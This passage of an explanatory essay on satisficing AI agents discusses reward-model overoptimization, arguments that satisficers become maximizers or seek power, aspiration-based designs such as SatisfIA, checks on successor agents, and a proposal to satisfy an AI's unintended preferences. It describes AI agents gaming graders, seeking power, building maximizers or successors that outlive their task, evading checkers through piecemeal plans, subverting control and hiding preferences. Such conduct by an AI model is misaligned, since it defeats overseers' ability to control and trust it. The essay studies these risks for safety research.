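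Reddy and Karmakar instead kept correcting the checker, a reward model, during training. When they left the reward model fixed, its scores rose while the share of programs that worked fell by 90%. When they regularly retrained it on the real results of a tenth of the programs, the final success rate was six times as high.

A threshold also needs to be reset when the agent changes. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker version of the same model using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger version's wrong answers than the weaker version's. When the threshold was reset for each version so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. Upgrading the agent without resetting the threshold can therefore make the check more lenient.

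## Would a satisficing agent still seek power or become a maximizer?

Many different actions may pass even a perfectly accurate check, so a satisficer still has to choose among them. A courier who must get at least 50 parcels delivered by Friday could drive the usual round, or hire a contractor who will do anything to deliver as many parcels as possible, including stealing vans. Both plans meet the threshold, and the satisficing rule doesn't favour either. The problem is more serious for an agent that can write programs or change its own code, because it could create a maximizer very easily.

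### The easy way to reach a threshold

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. In his example, utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, so the agent can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

Since a satisficer sometimes passes up the decision with the highest expected utility, Armstrong argued that, in general,

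E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

Any plan that would bring the satisficer up to its threshold should work at least as well if a maximizer carries it out. If the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless designers rule out every version of this change. He made an exception for cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer.

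The word "want" in the title overstates the argument. The inequality implies that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable action, but a satisficer that thinks of an ordinary acceptable plan first will take that plan instead. The danger depends on how the agent searches for plans and how easily it can rewrite itself as a maximizer.

In the discussion under the article, a reader described a case where a satisficer can't reach its threshold without changing. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, and she enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she declines the 9. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would decline it and can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally meets her threshold by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

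Sally doesn't have to become a maximizer in everything, though, because committing to refuse the first prize would also bring her to 9. An agent that chooses whole policies instead of single actions would refuse it anyway. This agent acts like a maximizer in Sally's game because only the best policy reaches the threshold. When several policies reach it, the agent can choose any of them, but this happens less often as the threshold rises.

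### Maximizing the chance of success

An agent can also be a maximizer from the start if its designer carelessly has it make meeting the threshold as likely as possible. Let V be 1 if the outcome meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of V is the probability of success, so this agent maximizes expected V. A courier of this kind that is 99% sure 50 parcels will arrive can get to 99.9% by sending duplicates, and higher still by taking control of the roads, so its modest goal doesn't limit its effort.

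Putting the threshold on expected utility removes that incentive but creates another problem. Another reader pointed out that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10. Armstrong's satisficer would accept this gamble, even though it would almost certainly get nothing. Designers can avoid both problems by asking for a probability of success below 100%, such as 95%. The agent then has no reason to pursue the last few percentage points, though it isn't forbidden to do so.

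Armstrong later described agents that have no general reason to become maximizers, because they judge their options by a function of expected utility that rises to some point and then falls. For example, an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be as close as possible to 9 would overshoot if it became a paperclip maximizer.

No other utility function would work as a replacement either. If the agent can make either no paperclips or 18, it prefers a coin toss between them to either outcome, because the toss averages 9. An expected-utility maximizer never prefers a fair coin toss to both outcomes, since it values the toss halfway between them. The agent might still build a maximizer as a tool, for example to gather materials. One of Armstrong's readers considered this the real danger, since such a helper could keep going after the agent was satisfied.

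### Counting the goals that favour power

A satisficer might also seek power without building or becoming a maximizer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) examined this by asking what an agent would do under most of the goals it could have. Roughly, they count an agent as seeking power when it moves to states from which it can reach many others.

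The simplest example is a position in the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get an apple or a cherry. The endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

| Value of dying | Number of goals | Maximizer dies | Satisficer dies | Random agent dies |
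|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The maximizer survives under four goals and dies under two. For the satisficer, survival is likelier than death under two goals and equally likely under four, and death is never likelier. (The paper describes two-thirds of the goals as favouring survival for the satisficer too, but its own figures give one-third.)

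The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. Among all the ways to shuffle any utility function's values among the outcomes, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for maximizers, satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outcomes, quantilizers, and even agents that minimize utility. It holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

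An agent that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random has the same tendency. Averaged over the six goals, all three agents in the table die exactly a third of the time, so the theorem can't show how much danger satisficing removes. More of the possible endings leave the agent alive than dead, and satisficing doesn't reverse that. This count also doesn't measure how far an agent would go to keep its options open, which is what makes a capable maximizer frightening.

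The result for quantilizers also assumes that they draw from all outcomes with equal probability. A quantilizer that instead draws from human behaviour is at most 1/q times as likely to grab power as people are. The theorem also doesn't cover a satisficer that prefers familiar actions among the acceptable ones, because such an agent doesn't decide by expected utility alone.

It also matters which goals get shuffled. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible moves at the start. Suppose climbing down a ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. Most goals that attach rewards to the next move favour one of the other four, so the agent tends to die, whereas most goals that attach rewards to where the player ends up favour climbing down.

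The theorem doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce each goal. It counts every shuffled version of a reward equally, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world, and that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward at all. They speculate that better training methods will produce more power-seeking. For example, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can make it leave. A method that explores the whole level can learn to pursue goals in any room, and most of those goals require leaving the first one.

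### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a target range. In one example, an AI system managing the climate has to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. Such goals usually leave the agent room to choose safer actions. A satisficer with only a lower limit may still produce as much as it can, but one that also has an upper limit may not.

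*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* covers the simplest case, where the agent tries to make the expected total of one quantity equal a target. The agent has a correct model of a Markov decision process, sees the state and can never return to an earlier one. Before acting, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

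1. For each action, set an action target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
4. Take the action and see what state results.
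5. Give the new state a target at the same relative position in its range as the action target had in the action's range.

Suppose a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

| First action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
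|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the range for the bus. If the robot takes the bus and reaches the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets that target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the target falls to zero. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

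The robot could instead walk with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. The target after walking is 3, so it buys three apples if it walks. The average is again 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The variance is 1.25, compared with 4.25 for the bus, so a robot that also cares about predictability should prefer this plan.

The algorithm always achieves the target on average if the model is correct and the target is within the starting state's range. But individual outcomes can be terrible even when their average meets the target. The article points out that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with the probabilities set to give the right average. The algorithm's intermediate targets make it easier to avoid such extremes, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

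### Using the freedom that remains

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The acceptable combinations of expected totals form a convex set, so any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks this set to fit what it can still achieve.

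Because of the shrinking, even an agent that starts with only a lower limit can later acquire upper limits below the maximum. It then avoids maximizing in more situations than a plain satisficer would.

To choose among the remaining actions, Dima and colleagues suggest criteria such as staying close to a default policy learned from people and preferring states with low "disordering potential". This potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state. If nothing happens by chance, it is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. At one setting of the method, the agent is 125 times as likely to choose an action that leaves 8 sequences open as one that leaves 1,000. This preference works directly against the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe, because states with many open futures give an agent power.

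A predictable future can still be bad. For example, Pac-Man's death has the lowest possible disordering potential because it leaves him nothing to do. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such criterion outright, since that would reintroduce the problems of optimization. Their agent combines several criteria and picks an action at random, favouring those that score well.

The experiments so far have tested whether the method works but have barely tested whether it is safe. To set up its calculations for d quantities, the agent must find d + 1 suitable reference policies. In 1,000 random ten-step environments for each d from 1 to 8, it needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. Dima and colleagues also show a single run on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent's final target was still within its starting range.

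Agents have proved harder to train to hit a target than to program to plan for one. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) describes work from a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig. At every step, the simplest agent aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. In one small environment with a maximum of 20 points, it averaged 20λ², so setting λ to one half gave 5 points instead of the intended 10.

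Agents that passed a target from step to step did well on bandit problems but struggled elsewhere. They have to know how much each action is worth, while a maximizer only has to know which is best. Early in training they underestimated these values, so they took the highest-value actions and overshot their targets. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode. On the boat race, the main method needed about a million training steps to match a simpler one that subtracts each reward from the target. These tests measured whether the agents hit their targets, not whether they raced properly.

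A target range answers Armstrong's original argument, because an agent that became a maximizer of the same quantity would overshoot it. But the range doesn't stop the agent from building a maximizer of something else. In 2024, the project considered a rule against causing other agents to maximize but left it outside its scope.

### What a check on the action adds

If the courier requires verification, the checker has to establish a lower bound on the value of hiring the ruthless contractor. Whether it can do so depends on what that value includes.

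If the standard counts only delivered parcels, a contractor with a flawless record will pass. If it also subtracts any harm done by people the courier hires, the checker has to put an upper limit on the harm this contractor might do. Nobody can set such a limit for someone who will do anything, so the check fails and the courier drives the usual round. The same applies to an AI agent that proposes a more capable successor. A proof that the successor will finish the task doesn't help if the standard ignores the successor's other actions or stops counting before the successor stops running.

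Such a broad standard would take a lot of resources to apply, and it would reject many harmless helpers because the checker can't predict everything they might do. Designers can get part of the benefit from a narrower rule, such as forbidding the agent to start any program that outlives its task. A computer can enforce this rule, but the agent could still persuade a person to start the program. The agent could also assemble a successor from steps that each look harmless, such as renting a server and copying a file, so the checker has to judge the whole plan.

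### Giving an AI system what it wants

All these designs assume that a developer can choose the agent's goal, but training may give an AI system preferences that nobody intended, such as a desire for high scores from its grader. A 2026 proposal would have developers satisfy any such preference that is easy to satisfy, as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. For example, they could award full marks after every task and use the marks to update an undeployed copy of the model. A small bonus for good work would give the system a reason to keep trying.

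The more a system gains by cooperating, the less reliable the monitoring has to be, as is also true when an agent is rewarded for admitting defeat. If cooperating gives the system 99% of what it could get and getting caught gives it nothing, subversion has a higher expected value only if the chance of getting caught is below 1%. This assumes that the system has no other unwanted goals and trusts the developers to keep rewarding it.

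The proposal's author doubts both assumptions. If a system cares mostly about its score and a little about long-term power, it may act mainly on the second desire once the first is satisfied. It may also overestimate its own chance of success, or suspect that the developers will stop rewarding it once they no longer need its cooperation. The author doesn't expect the method to restrain AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity, and considers preventing unintended preferences the better defence.

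People who commented on drafts disagreed most about how useful a satisfied system would be. Some couldn't see why it would work less well, while others thought it would almost certainly slack off. More training might restore the effort, but it could also make the system harder to satisfy. But a system that mostly wants to help might do better work on tasks that are hard to check, because it would no longer need to impress a grader.

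Developers would also need to learn what a system wants. The author tried this in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a charitable donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model largely denied having preferences of the relevant kind, though it chose the donation once. Two conversations are too few to establish whether the denial was accurate, and a system that expected developers to disapprove of its preferences would also have reason to deny having them.
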